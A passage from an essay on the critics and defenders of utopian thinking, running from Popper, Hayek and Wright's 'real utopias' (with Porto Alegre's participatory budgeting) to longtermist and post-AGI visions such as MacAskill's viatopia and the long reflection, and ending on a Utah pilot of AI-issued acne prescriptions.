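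Counting the Nazis as utopian also makes the term very broad. If it applies to anyone who wants a territory without some of its inhabitants, it applies to the Serb nationalists Weitz discusses and to many conquerors. The claim that utopian ideas cause mass killing would then mean little more than that people who plan to get rid of a population often try to do it.

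## The case for utopian thinking

Utopian hopes helped start the Great Leap Forward, but that doesn't mean people should stop imagining better societies. Popper himself thought a reader might gain a great deal from a story about a perfect island. Defenders of utopian thinking go further and argue that people who never imagine a different society misjudge the one they have, and are unprepared when a chance to change it comes.

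### Showing that things could be otherwise

In More's *Utopia*, people work six hours a day. The narrator expects readers to doubt that this would produce enough, and answers that other countries support many people who do no useful work, such as noblemen and their retainers. If half the adults do all the work in twelve hours a day, the same work takes six hours when everyone shares it. A reader who thinks long hours are unavoidable must now find a mistake in this reasoning. The argument makes long hours look like a choice. The story alone would prove nothing, since More could just as easily have written about a two-hour day.

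The sociologist Karl Mannheim, whose hopes for a planning parliament Hayek rejected, put this function at the centre of *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). He called an idea utopian if it does not fit the existing order and tends to break up that order when people act on it. He called ideas ideological if they also go beyond reality but leave the order standing, as Christian brotherly love did in a society based on serfdom. Mannheim observed that people who benefit from an order tend to dismiss as impossible whatever is impossible only within that order. However, he could reliably tell utopias from ideologies only in retrospect, by seeing which ideas people had realized, so his distinction is little help to anyone deciding what to attempt.

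The German philosopher Ernst Bloch tried to find a way to tell utopias apart before anyone acted on them. In *The Principle of Hope*, published in the 1950s, he found utopian wishes in daydreams, fairy tales and music as well as in politics. He called a utopia abstract if it was only a wish, and concrete if it anticipated something that existing conditions had made possible. But someone has to judge which possibilities are real. Bloch, a Marxist who had defended Stalin's show trials in the 1930s, relied on Marx's account of where history was heading, so his distinction did not keep him from the mistake Popper called historicism.

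### Educating desire

The British sociologist Ruth Levitas treats utopia as a method of inquiry. In *Where there is no vision, the people perish*, Levitas (2017) argues that most utopias are hypotheses about a better society, which people should criticize and revise rather than expect or want to carry out in full. Her method involves describing an alternative society in concrete detail and looking for the unstated picture of a good society in ordinary politics, for example in the hopes of people who voted for Brexit. It also involves asking what each picture assumes about human nature and happiness.

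Utopian novels can change what their readers want, a process the French writer Miguel Abensour called "the education of desire". In *Looking Backward* (1888), the American writer Edward Bellamy described Boston in the year 2000. The state owns all industry, drafts everyone into an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45, and gives them all the same income. The English socialist William Morris disliked this regimented life and replied in 1890 with *News from Nowhere*. In his future England, people work because they enjoy it, there is no money, and the Houses of Parliament are used to store manure. A reader who wanted shorter hours when starting Bellamy's book might want a different kind of work after reading Morris's.

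The idea exposes a gap in Popper's advice to start from the evils people complain about. People seldom complain about lacking something they have never imagined. Sony's surveys, for example, found no demand for the Walkman. But "education" implies that readers learn to want better things, and Levitas has no way to test whether they do, apart from more criticism. Readers also learn much less about a society from a book than they would by living in it.

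In a 2007 lecture, *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society*, Levitas said that the danger of utopia comes mainly from treating it as a goal instead of a method. An author cannot fully control which way readers treat it. By 1891 Bellamy's readers had founded more than 160 clubs in the United States, which campaigned peacefully for the government to take over industry.

Levitas's own method can turn into a goal too. She wants people to imagine societies as whole systems, because work, family life and morals affect one another. This is harmless on paper, where an author can fix mistakes. But she also endorses the geographer David Harvey's view that replacing capitalism requires "seizing state power" and reworking the institutions that support private property and markets. She wants people to negotiate their vision of the future collectively, which answers part of the worry about coercion but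 not Popper's objection that nobody can trace the results of changing so much at once.

### Refusing to draw the picture

Another way to avoid blueprints is never to describe the ideal society. In *Picture Imperfect* (2005), the American historian Russell Jacoby distinguished blueprint utopians, who may specify everything down to clothes and mealtimes, from "iconoclastic" utopians, who long for a different society but refuse to picture it. He found iconoclastic utopians mainly among German-Jewish thinkers, including Bloch and the anarchist Gustav Landauer, and linked their refusal to the biblical ban on images of God.

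Iconoclastic utopians have no design to impose, so objections to detailed designs do not apply to them. But without a description of the intended society, people cannot criticize it, as Levitas's method requires, or check whether a policy leads towards it. A leader could present almost any sacrifice as a step on the way. Marx also declined to describe the future in detail, but his followers in Russia still started rebuilding society. There is little evidence of how the utopians Jacoby admires would have governed. Landauer held office for about a week in Munich's revolutionary government of April 1919, and soldiers who helped to crush the revolution killed him in May.

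### Wright's three tests

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright wanted utopians to describe institutions and then test them. In *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, Wright (2012) summarized Hayek as believing that deliberate social change has more bad unintended consequences than good ones, and that larger changes have worse ones. Wright thought this too pessimistic, but accepted that history contains too many examples of such harm to ignore.

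His answer was to study "real utopias", mostly institutions that people can build now and that would also belong in the society they hope for. He proposed three tests:

1. Desirability: does the institution serve the right values? Wright's were equality, democracy and environmental sustainability.
2. Viability: if people created it, would it go on producing the results they wanted, or would side effects undermine it?
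3. Achievability: can people get there from where they are now?

In an earlier article, *Compass Points* (2006), Wright gave central planning as an example of an idea that failed the test of viability. Socialists had good reasons to want a rationally planned economy, but its unintended effects defeated its purpose. Several governments did introduce central planning, so people can put an unviable idea into practice.

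Wright thought researchers should concentrate on viability, because nobody can predict what will be politically possible in thirty years. He also argued that beliefs about what is possible affect what is possible, because people are more likely to campaign for an institution once they think it would work. Social limits differ in this way from physical ones such as the speed of light, which was a limit before anyone discovered it.

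Unlike Popper, Wright looked for reforms that would belong in an ideal society. He supported affirmative action as a necessary weapon against racism, but did not count it as a real utopia because a society that had overcome racism would not need it. A public library, which lends books to people who need them whether or not they can pay, does count. Popper condemned this way of choosing reforms in 1947, and Lipsey and Lancaster proved that adding one part of an ideal can make an imperfect society worse. Wright's safeguard was to ask whether the part would work under present conditions. He thought a generous basic income, for example, might succeed in a country with a strong work ethic and fail in one without it.

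### Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre

One of Wright's examples, participatory budgeting in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, has a long enough record to be judged by all three tests. The left-wing Workers' Party took office there in 1989, when the city had more than a million people and about a fifth of families lived in informal settlements. The party let residents decide how to spend part of the city's budget. Neighbourhood assemblies proposed projects such as paving a street or laying a sewer, and elected delegates in each of 16 regions ranked them. A council of residents then divided the money among the regions, and the city published a list of the projects it planned to carry out.

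The scheme did well on desirability. Abers, Brandão and colleagues (2018) report in *Porto Alegre* that 30.3 per cent of participants in 1998 earned less than twice the minimum wage, compared with 11.4 per cent of the city's population. The very poorest took part less, probably because they had less time and information. The share of households with sewer connections rose from 46 per cent in 1989 to 85 per cent in 2002, and the city spent more per person in the poorest regions. But it was also spending more on infrastructure overall, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the assemblies.

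Comparing many cities gives better evidence. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, followed Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004. Those that adopted participatory budgeting raised the share of their budgets going to health and sanitation by 2 to 3 percentage points more than the others, without spending more in total. Their infant mortality also fell by one or two deaths per 1,000 infants more than elsewhere. Researchers writing for Good Authority found a larger drop, of almost 20 per cent, in places that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years, and a stronger effect under Workers' Party mayors. Mayors chose whether to adopt it, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of mayor who did, though Gonçalves's results held up in several checks for this problem.

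Viability is more doubtful. The Workers' Party lost the mayor's office in the 2004 election, and its successors kept the assemblies but gave them less priority. By the end of 2004 the city had completed 82 per cent (about 4,560) of the 5,556 projects residents had chosen since 1994. By early 2017 it had completed only 42 per cent (about 1,560) of the 3,712 they chose from 2005 to 2016. A new mayor suspended the scheme in March 2017. Recorded attendance had stayed fairly stable, so a collapse in public interest does not explain the scheme's decline. Lefebvre (2024), in *Changing Urban Movements Repertoires Following the Erosion of Porto Alegre's Participatory Budgeting*, found that neighbourhood groups in one district made much less use of the assemblies as these lost influence. Although the scheme's founders had hoped to end politics by personal favour, the groups turned to a new combination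 of informal personal contacts with officials and work by activists who held posts inside the administration.

Some of the trouble began before the change of government. The assemblies chose street paving and sewers well but struggled with long-term planning. Participants insisted that the city pay for a major cross-town road with an outside loan, so that it would not compete with their own projects for funds. The city also ran short of money, and federal transfers fell. A later law required the city's legislature to approve the list of projects, but did not speed up the work. Abers and colleagues conclude that the scheme depended on the commitment of the city's leaders. Its supporters could not guarantee that commitment, so the scheme was only conditionally viable in Wright's terms.

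Porto Alegre achieved participatory budgeting without a revolution, and by 2013 about 2,700 governments around the world had some version of it. Governments can copy the meetings much more easily than the commitment to act on them. The scheme's success also does not show that Wright's larger hope, an alternative to capitalism, is achievable, since even in the early 1990s residents controlled only about 15 per cent of one city's budget.

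Wikipedia, another of Wright's examples, has lasted better. Few people would have predicted that unpaid volunteers could write an encyclopedia with more than 4 million articles in English by 2012. But an article costs almost nothing to copy or correct, so Wikipedia's success is little evidence of who should pay for sewers.

### A standard that nobody will meet

Wright asked what people could achieve. The philosopher David Estlund argues that a standard of justice can be correct even if people will certainly never meet it. Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, and later in a book with the same title, reasons as follows:

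1. If people cannot do something, justice does not require it of them. (Estlund grants this for the sake of argument.)
2. The fact that people will not do something does not show that they cannot.
3. So the fact that no society will ever meet a standard does not show that the standard is wrong.

Estlund will never dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, but he easily could. Likewise, the fact that people will never meet a standard does not show that they can't. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020) argues that selfishness would not excuse people from a standard even if human nature made them unable to meet it. Bill is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish, but his selfishness does not excuse him. The same selfishness would not excuse Nina, and it would not excuse anyone if everyone shared it.

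The argument shows that a fault is still a fault when everyone shares it, but it doesn't show which motives are faults. Bill's case is easy because we already think he should be less selfish. A father who cannot bring himself to care equally for his daughter and a stranger's child is not obviously doing anything wrong, and a theory of justice that requires him to care equally needs a separate argument.

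Estlund's argument also does not address two of the main objections to utopias, because they are about what people cannot do. Even perfect goodwill would not give Hayek's planners the knowledge they lack or make Berlin's conflicting values compatible. Estlund can answer that a just society need not be centrally planned or perfect in every way, but then he has to say what it does require.

Estlund separates whether a standard is true from what to do about it. Suppose a society of impartial citizens would be better off without a system for compensating victims of injustice, because such systems encourage people to think selfishly. Say that society scores 90 and the present one, with selfish citizens and compensation, scores 50. If the government abolishes compensation and people stay selfish, the score falls to 20. Abolition is a reasonable gamble only if the chance that people will become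 impartial is above three in seven, or about 43 per cent. If they certainly won't, the government should keep the system, although justice still requires people to be impartial. Estlund accepts that pursuing a hopeless standard can be wasteful or disastrous.

Estlund also argues that people can be required to do something that nobody can make them do. A school may require a teenager to arrive on time even though his parents cannot make him. Similarly, justice may require everyone to stop favouring relatives when hiring, although nobody could get everyone to stop. This is a useful warning to planners, because moving from "people should be less selfish" to "the government must make people less selfish" shifts the requirement from individuals to the government and leads to the attempt to remake people that Popper feared.

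A standard that gives so little guidance can still be worth studying. *Justice in Theory and Practice* counts Estlund among the critics of "practicalism", the view that theories of justice exist to guide political action. He points out that people value pure mathematics without expecting to use it, and argues that someone who cares about justice should want to understand it. This is a good reason to study ideal justice, but it doesn't give a government a reason to aim at it.

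### The critics' own ideals

Hayek wanted his fellow liberals to be more utopian. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), he wrote that he thought many able writers and teachers were socialists partly because, for half a century, only socialists had offered a picture of a future society. Liberals had won most of what they wanted and turned to details, and politicians rewarded them for being practical. "What we lack is a liberal Utopia," he wrote. He called for thinkers who would work for an ideal even if they were unlikely to achieve it soon, and leave compromises to politicians.

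Hayek's reason was close to the one Wright gave sixty years later. He observed that people who limited themselves to what seemed practicable often found that even this became politically impossible, because others had changed public opinion. Britain's controls on moving money abroad illustrate how far opinion can shift. Hayek attacked such controls in *The Road to Serfdom*, when they seemed a permanent part of economic policy, and Margaret Thatcher's government abolished them in 1979. The growth of international banking and other pressures also favoured abolition, so Hayek's ideal was at most one cause.

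A liberal utopia differs from an economic plan because it consists of general rules that leave people to pursue their own aims. But the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that a society run by markets was itself a utopian design. In *The Great Transformation*, published in 1944, the same year as *The Road to Serfdom*, he called the self-regulating market a "stark utopia". Such a market requires labour, land and money to be bought and sold like other goods, although nobody produces people or land to sell them. Polanyi thought a society that let prices alone decide what happened to people and land would destroy itself.

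Polanyi's main example was England's New Poor Law of 1834. Parliament wanted to stop parishes from topping up low wages, so that the poor would have to compete for work. It set up a central commission in London to replace local relief with workhouses for people fit to work. People with no common theory passed the later laws that limited working hours and made factories safer, mostly in response to particular harms. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," Polanyi wrote. On his account, the people who restrained the market acted more like Popper's piecemeal reformers than the people who created it did.

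Polanyi was right that legislators can pursue a free market as single-mindedly as a planned economy. But markets had existed for centuries before the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, and many parishes kept giving relief outside the workhouse after it passed, so the Act was less of a blueprint in practice than on paper. Hayek could also reply that he had rejected strict laissez-faire in *The Road to Serfdom* and accepted limits on working hours. That reply fits badly with his 1949 essay, in which he complained that a merely "reasonable freedom of trade" would never inspire anyone.

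Popper's open society is also an ideal. Its members are free to criticize any institution and can remove their government without bloodshed. No country fully meets this ideal, and Popper wanted people to defend and extend it. Unlike a blueprint, it leaves open who should own the factories and what the schools should teach, and people can check today whether their country meets it. It is still not neutral, because a community that protects its faith from all criticism cannot be an open society.

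### Which defences meet the target

Blueprint utopians choose an ideal, design institutions to match it, rebuild society and hold to the same aim until they finish. Mannheim, Bloch and Jacoby defend hoping for a different society, and Estlund defends judging the present one by a demanding standard. Neither the hope nor the standard requires a design or a plan, so these defences don't answer the critics' main arguments, which are about blueprints. They do answer Popper's advice to give up dreaming about distant ideals, which his arguments never supported. Levitas also leaves the main arguments unanswered when she treats utopia as a method, but those arguments do apply to her call to transform the whole system.

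Wright comes closer to what the critics attack, because he lets a distant ideal influence which reforms to attempt now. His defence is persuasive largely because he gives up the rest of the procedure and tests institutions one at a time. A city that tries participatory budgeting can abandon it, as Porto Alegre did. In his 1949 essay, Hayek went further in one respect, because he wanted thinkers to hold to their principles until people had fully realized them, however long it took. This resembles the blueprint utopian's determination to keep to the plan, but Hayek relied on persuasion, so voters could always refuse. None of these writers shows that anyone could design a whole society in advance, or that a government should keep to such a design after people have stopped wanting it.

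## Whether plans for life after AGI are utopian

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists work on preparing for AGI, and critics accuse them and AI companies of repeating the mistakes that Popper and Berlin described. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make this accusation in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for longtermism and six related movements. The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani drew on Popper earlier, in "A Case Against Strong Longtermism" (2020).

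### The charge against AI companies

In Salon, Torres quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to help with everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who expects "abundance at a scale that is difficult to imagine". Torres objects that people who expect so much will consider hardly any means off limits. This is close to Berlin's argument about final solutions. Torres also objects that utopias leave people out, and interviews Monika Bielskyte, a futures consultant, who points out that disabled people are missing from nearly all utopian stories and asks what happened to them.

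Torres gives examples of harm that the promised abundance might seem to excuse, accusing AI companies of stealing intellectual property and noting that some workers earned $1.32 an hour for sifting through horrific material. These are serious complaints, but clothing companies also exploit people, without promising utopia. Bielskyte suspects that some technology leaders talk about utopia mainly to disguise their pursuit of profit. If so, labour law would do more good than criticism of their ideals.

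Blueprint utopians design institutions to fit an ideal, but the passages Torres quotes describe no institutions. They leave open who would own the machines and how anyone could remove the people controlling them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds this omission typical of the heads of AI companies and objects that curing cancer and solving energy would leave the hard questions about power unanswered. The companies are therefore more open to the opposite criticism, that they are changing all of society without a plan.

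Some plans for life after AGI fit what Popper called historicism better than they fit what he called utopianism. Developers often argue that AGI is coming whoever builds it, so responsible people should build it first. Popper argued that nobody can predict history scientifically, because the growth of knowledge affects its course and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. This doesn't rule out forecasting a trend, such as the falling price of computing, for a few years. But a belief that AGI is inevitable can also help make it inevitable, if each company builds it only because it expects the others to.

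Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. This is too strong, because evaluators do test general-purpose models for particular dangers, such as helping hackers. The objection applies better to the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity, since companies that make this promise seldom say what would count as breaking it.

### Amodei's list and Bostrom's question

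Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a much more detailed account in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He hoped it would prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, treat mental illness and help poor countries grow quickly. Most of these goals pass Popper's test because they address evils that sufferers can describe without a theory of the good society. Amodei left open how people would earn a living once AI could do nearly everything. He also criticized people who talk about AGI like prophets leading their followers to salvation.

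His section on politics comes closer to a utopian plan. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. The plan describes how to reach a largely democratic world, but it has no blueprint for the society that would result. Popper, who wanted an international police force, might have shared the aim.

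Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) mostly explores what would give people a purpose if technology had solved every practical problem. It skips over how that would happen. People without jobs could still bring up children and exercise, but Bostrom then supposes that a machine would be a better parent and that a pill would replace the exercise. His answers include pleasure and setting goals for oneself, as people do in games. Nobody could use the book as a programme. In his short "Letter from Utopia" (2008), a being from a blissful future urges readers to make that future happen. The letter does recommend an ideal, but it doesn't describe any institutions either.

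### What the living owe to later generations

In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper opposed sacrificing people for the future. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Every generation is temporary, so none is merely a stage on the way to another.
2. All generations have an equal right to consideration.
3. Nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness.
4. So nobody may make one generation miserable for the happiness of later ones, however many of them would benefit.
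5. Our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next.

The last claim doesn't follow from the others. If all generations deserve equal consideration, Popper needs a further reason to put the nearest ones first. He could say that we know more about what the nearest generations need, and that each generation can look after its successor. That is a good reason to leave planning the schools of 2300 to people living closer to that date, but it does not apply to extinction, which leaves no successor to look after.

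Longtermists start from the same premise of equal consideration. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill add that future people may vastly outnumber the living and that some present actions predictably affect them. Masrani attacked a sentence in the 2019 version that said we can often "simply ignore all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years" when evaluating actions. Greaves and MacAskill left that sentence out of the 2021 version. Masrani also objected that they treated guesses about the far future as no less reliable than data about the present.

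Suppose a programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, saving on average 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If the same money could save a million people from malaria, someone who counted only the living would spend it on malaria. If human survival would lead to another 8 trillion lives, a longtermist would choose the programme, because it would add 800 million future lives on average. If the money could save only 500,000 people from malaria, both would choose the programme. So the two would often agree about preventing extinction, and Masrani's objection matters most when the programme is the better choice only if future lives count.

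Choosing the programme over fighting malaria leaves people without help, which is different from deliberately making them miserable. Longtermists usually accept limits on deliberate harm. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that concern for the long term does not justify violating people's rights, and Toby Ord warns against fanaticism in *The Precipice* (2020). These limits have to hold however large the expected gain is, or a planner could again justify a million deaths for the sake of a trillion lives.

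People also may not keep to such limits. In 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to longtermist causes, of fraud after about $8 billion of customers' money went missing from his cryptocurrency exchange. Rob Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, said the case suggested that people are more willing than he had thought to use a philosophy to excuse wrongdoing in pursuit of power. MacAskill doubted that Bankman-Fried had carefully planned the fraud in order to do good.

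### MacAskill's viatopia

MacAskill wants to plan for the long term without choosing a final destination. In *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, the research nonprofit where he works, he defines viatopia as an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares aiming for viatopia to climbing to higher ground when lost, before choosing a route.

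He rejects utopianism because earlier generations were confident about the perfect society and were wrong in ways that later became obvious. He expects the same to happen to any utopia we design now. This objection is more modest than Berlin's because it allows that there may be a best society we have not yet recognized.

MacAskill describes a good intermediate society by adapting John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are useful to a society whatever future it aims for. He suggests wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants a society to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win. He thinks these arrangements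 should be hard to overturn.

The list is less neutral than it looks. The Amish restrict technology that they think would damage their way of life, so they would not regard more technological power as useful for every purpose. Avoiding war and catastrophe is much easier to defend as a neutral goal.

Hayek would probably have objected little to the goods themselves, since a society can become richer and trade more without a central plan. He would have worried about arranging debates so that better arguments win, since an authority that already knew which arguments were better would not need the debate. MacAskill could answer that science has procedures for criticism that work without such an authority, but these procedures depend partly on experiments, which are harder to run on moral questions.

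### Setting priorities without a destination

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with "protopianism", a name he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly and equates with Popper's piecemeal engineering. Protopians identify the most urgent near-term problems and solve them one by one. (Bielskyte uses "protopia" differently, for visions designed with the communities that earlier utopias left out.) MacAskill objects that superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people at everything, will bring many huge problems at once. People will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for security and wisdom, and he thinks protopianism gives them no basis for choosing.

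Popper did have a rule for setting priorities, which was to fight the most urgent evils first. A reformer can apply it to risks as well as to present suffering. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and each year there is also a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion. The expected toll of the catastrophe is 80 million deaths a year, so the reformer should tackle that risk first. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require any picture of where society is going. So MacAskill's objection works against people who attend only to visible problems, but not against piecemeal reform in general.

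The two approaches disagree more deeply about whether a merely good future is a problem. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, MacAskill argues that improving the future may matter as much as surviving to see it. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes the claim that raising the value of the future, if we survive, from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best possible would be as good as removing all risk of not surviving. This holds if the chance of survival is 80 per cent, because 0.8 × 12.5 and 1 × 10 both equal 10. If nobody was suffering in a future at 10 per cent of the best possible, Popper's reformer would see nothing urgent to fix, while MacAskill would think that humanity had lost nearly all the value it could have had.

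### Whether futures have a single ranking

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that "near-best" means at least 90 per cent as good as a future we could have had. This definition assumes we can put futures on a single scale and say how far apart they are, which Berlin denied.

Even philosophers who want to add up welfare disagree about how to count it. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* describes two theories about the value of a population. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If a billion people each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, the population's value is 1 billion on the totalist view and −1 billion on the critical-level view.

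A pluralist could reinterpret "near-best" to mean a future that many different moral views each rate highly. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) partly ask whether groups with very different moral views could reach a near-best future through compromise and trade. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes one such bargain, the "Stratified Utopia". People who care about family life and sacred places would keep the Earth and its surroundings, while people who want as much happiness as possible would use distant galaxies. Each side might get about 99 per cent of what it wanted.

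This answers Berlin well when values compete for resources, but not when they conflict over how to treat the same people. For example, a parent's freedom to help their child conflicts with giving all children an equal start. It also would not satisfy someone who thinks barely happy lives make the universe worse wherever they are.

MacAskill has since developed a theory in which variety itself makes a future better. On this "saturation view", further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). Berlin would have welcomed a future with many ways of life, but the theory still ranks futures by a formula. It also implies that more suffering of a kind that already exists matters less and less, which Popper would have rejected.

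### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", which MacAskill now regards as one possible form of viatopia. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gives a definition from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, in which humanity would spend a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, working out what is ultimately of value before doing anything as irreversible as spreading to the stars.

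The economist Robin Hanson gave the main objections in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021):

1. Many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously costly to reverse.
2. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government, with far more intrusive powers than it would need to prevent a nuclear war.
3. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal.
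4. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever.

Ord wanted only the minimum binding international rules needed to prevent catastrophe. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion of Hanson's post, one commenter suggests allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that cannot be reversed even in principle. Another replies that reversibility depends on the resources needed to undo a change, so it is unclear that this rule would forbid anything short of extinction. Such a narrow ban would need less government, but people might drift into a bad future while still debating.

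A longtermist may see little loss in waiting, since a delay of 10,000 years takes only one part in 100,000 from a future that would otherwise last a billion years. Hanson's fourth point changes the calculation. Suppose that reflection would raise the value of the future from 50 to 60 per cent of the best possible if it ended, but that the future would be worth nothing if it never did. Reflection is then worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below one in six.

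*For A Deep Reflection* argues for waiting before settling space, because people who had settled it a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them. It suggests that AI could make the wait much shorter by eventually helping people make more moral progress in a few years than they would make alone in 1,000. A reader replies that every step in a long argument may be wrong, so people should keep checking their conclusions by trying things. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, an argument with twenty steps has only a 36 per cent chance of being sound. The reader would rather people reflected while expanding into space, which would let them learn from their mistakes but could also spread those mistakes.

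In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, Stefan Torges distinguishes learning facts, which AI can speed up, from coming to value different things, which he thinks takes people's own experience. If an AI told you that after enough reflection you would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal, you would still not want to do it now. People could finish reflecting in months only by handing the future to imagined wiser versions of themselves, whose values might seem alien to them.

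Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition", which *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also surveys, would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster". This raises nearly the same worry that Berlin had about rulers who claim to know what people's "true selves" want. Yudkowsky added safeguards, including strong agreement before the AI acts and a final judge who can veto the result. But if people can refuse what their wiser selves supposedly want, their actual wishes still decide the outcome, and the AI's prediction about their true selves serves only as advice.

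### Markets and evolution as alternatives

Someone who distrusts both blueprints and long debates might let markets determine where society ends up. Governments would break up concentrations of power, tax harms such as pollution and otherwise leave people to trade. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. An efficient outcome can still be terrible. If one person owns nearly everything and 8 billion people are poor, nobody can help the poor without taking something from the owner. By a second theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome after suitable redistribution, but someone has to choose how much to redistribute because markets cannot.

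Markets also underfund things that many people each care about a little. Suppose each of a million people values a dollar spent on ending poverty elsewhere a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. If everyone gives a dollar, each gets a result worth $1,000 to them. But anyone who keeps their dollar reduces their own benefit by only a tenth of a cent, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI may not solve this problem, and that the problem seems to be a reason for having a government that can make people contribute.

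Another possibility is to keep many kinds of civilization going and let the better ones spread, much as Nozick hoped communities would filter out bad ideas. But the civilizations that spread may not be the ones where people live well, because those that conquer or grow rapidly could displace kinder ones. Preventing this would require rules, and writing them requires a view about what living well means.

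### Who decides what is on track

A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter objects that MacAskill's "we" hides the problem, because people who cannot agree on anything significant are unlikely to agree about the future. MacAskill proposes that they agree on a procedure. Wiblin reports that MacAskill compares this to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiments. However, the delegates also fixed some outcomes. They barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amending that clause before then, and no enslaved person took part in the decision.

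Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) examines how many people should hold power if the aim is a near-best future. In one simple model, a few "bodhisattvas" want to use the resources of distant space in the morally best way, a few "rivals" want to use them for something incompatible, and everyone else doesn't care. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of those resources. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a group of 100 randomly chosen rulers would achieve about 1 per cent of the possible value on average, because it would probably contain neither. A group of 10,000 would achieve about 43 per cent, and no group, however large, could average more than 50 per cent.

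The estimated best number of people to include is between 10,000 and a million after accounting for other considerations, such as the risk of including someone who would destroy everything. Forethought warns that these figures depend on guesses and leave out fairness, and it expects the best number to be higher. Even a million people would be about one in 8,000 of those now alive.

Popper thought political philosophy should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers could not do too much damage, and that Plato had misled it by asking "Who should rule?" instead. The bodhisattvas resemble Plato's philosophers in that the model defines them as the people with the right values. But the model also assumes that nobody can identify them beforehand, which supports spreading power widely, as Popper favoured. The model does not cover how the remaining 99.99 per cent of people could remove the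 rulers.

Viatopia overlaps heavily with Popper's open society. Both protect criticism and leave the final form of society undecided. But Popper's citizens can judge their society by whether they can criticize and replace its rulers. Viatopia must also be "on track", which nobody can check by looking at the present. When Wiblin asked whether the idea was vacuous, MacAskill called it a framework for organizing people's thinking. His essays since January 2026, listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, fill in parts of the framework, such as an international AGI project and the character of AI systems.

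The other difference is that MacAskill treats viatopia as a stage on the way to something better. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter would prefer viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer about how to live. Such a society would be nearly the same as Popper's, with more protection against catastrophe. It might never reach the near-best future that viatopia is supposed to lead to, if getting there requires a commitment that later generations cannot undo.

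## Trial and error when change is fast and hard to reverse

Popper's method of changing one thing and learning from the result works only if people can undo their mistakes. In full, it needs five conditions:

1. Small trials: a mistake harms few people.
2. Visible effects: people can find out what the trial did.
3. Time to react: they find out before the harm has spread too far to contain.
4. Power to reverse: someone can end the trial and restore most of what was there before.
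5. Freedom to criticize: anyone who notices a fault can safely report it, and the people in charge have to answer.

Some uses of AI meet all five conditions, while others might meet none.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year trial of an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

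The trial fits Popper's conditions well. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and does not handle severe acne. The state's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), grants permission for twelve months and bars the company from excluding liability for physical harm in its terms of service. The state can therefore end the trial by letting the agreement lapse, and injured patients can still sue.

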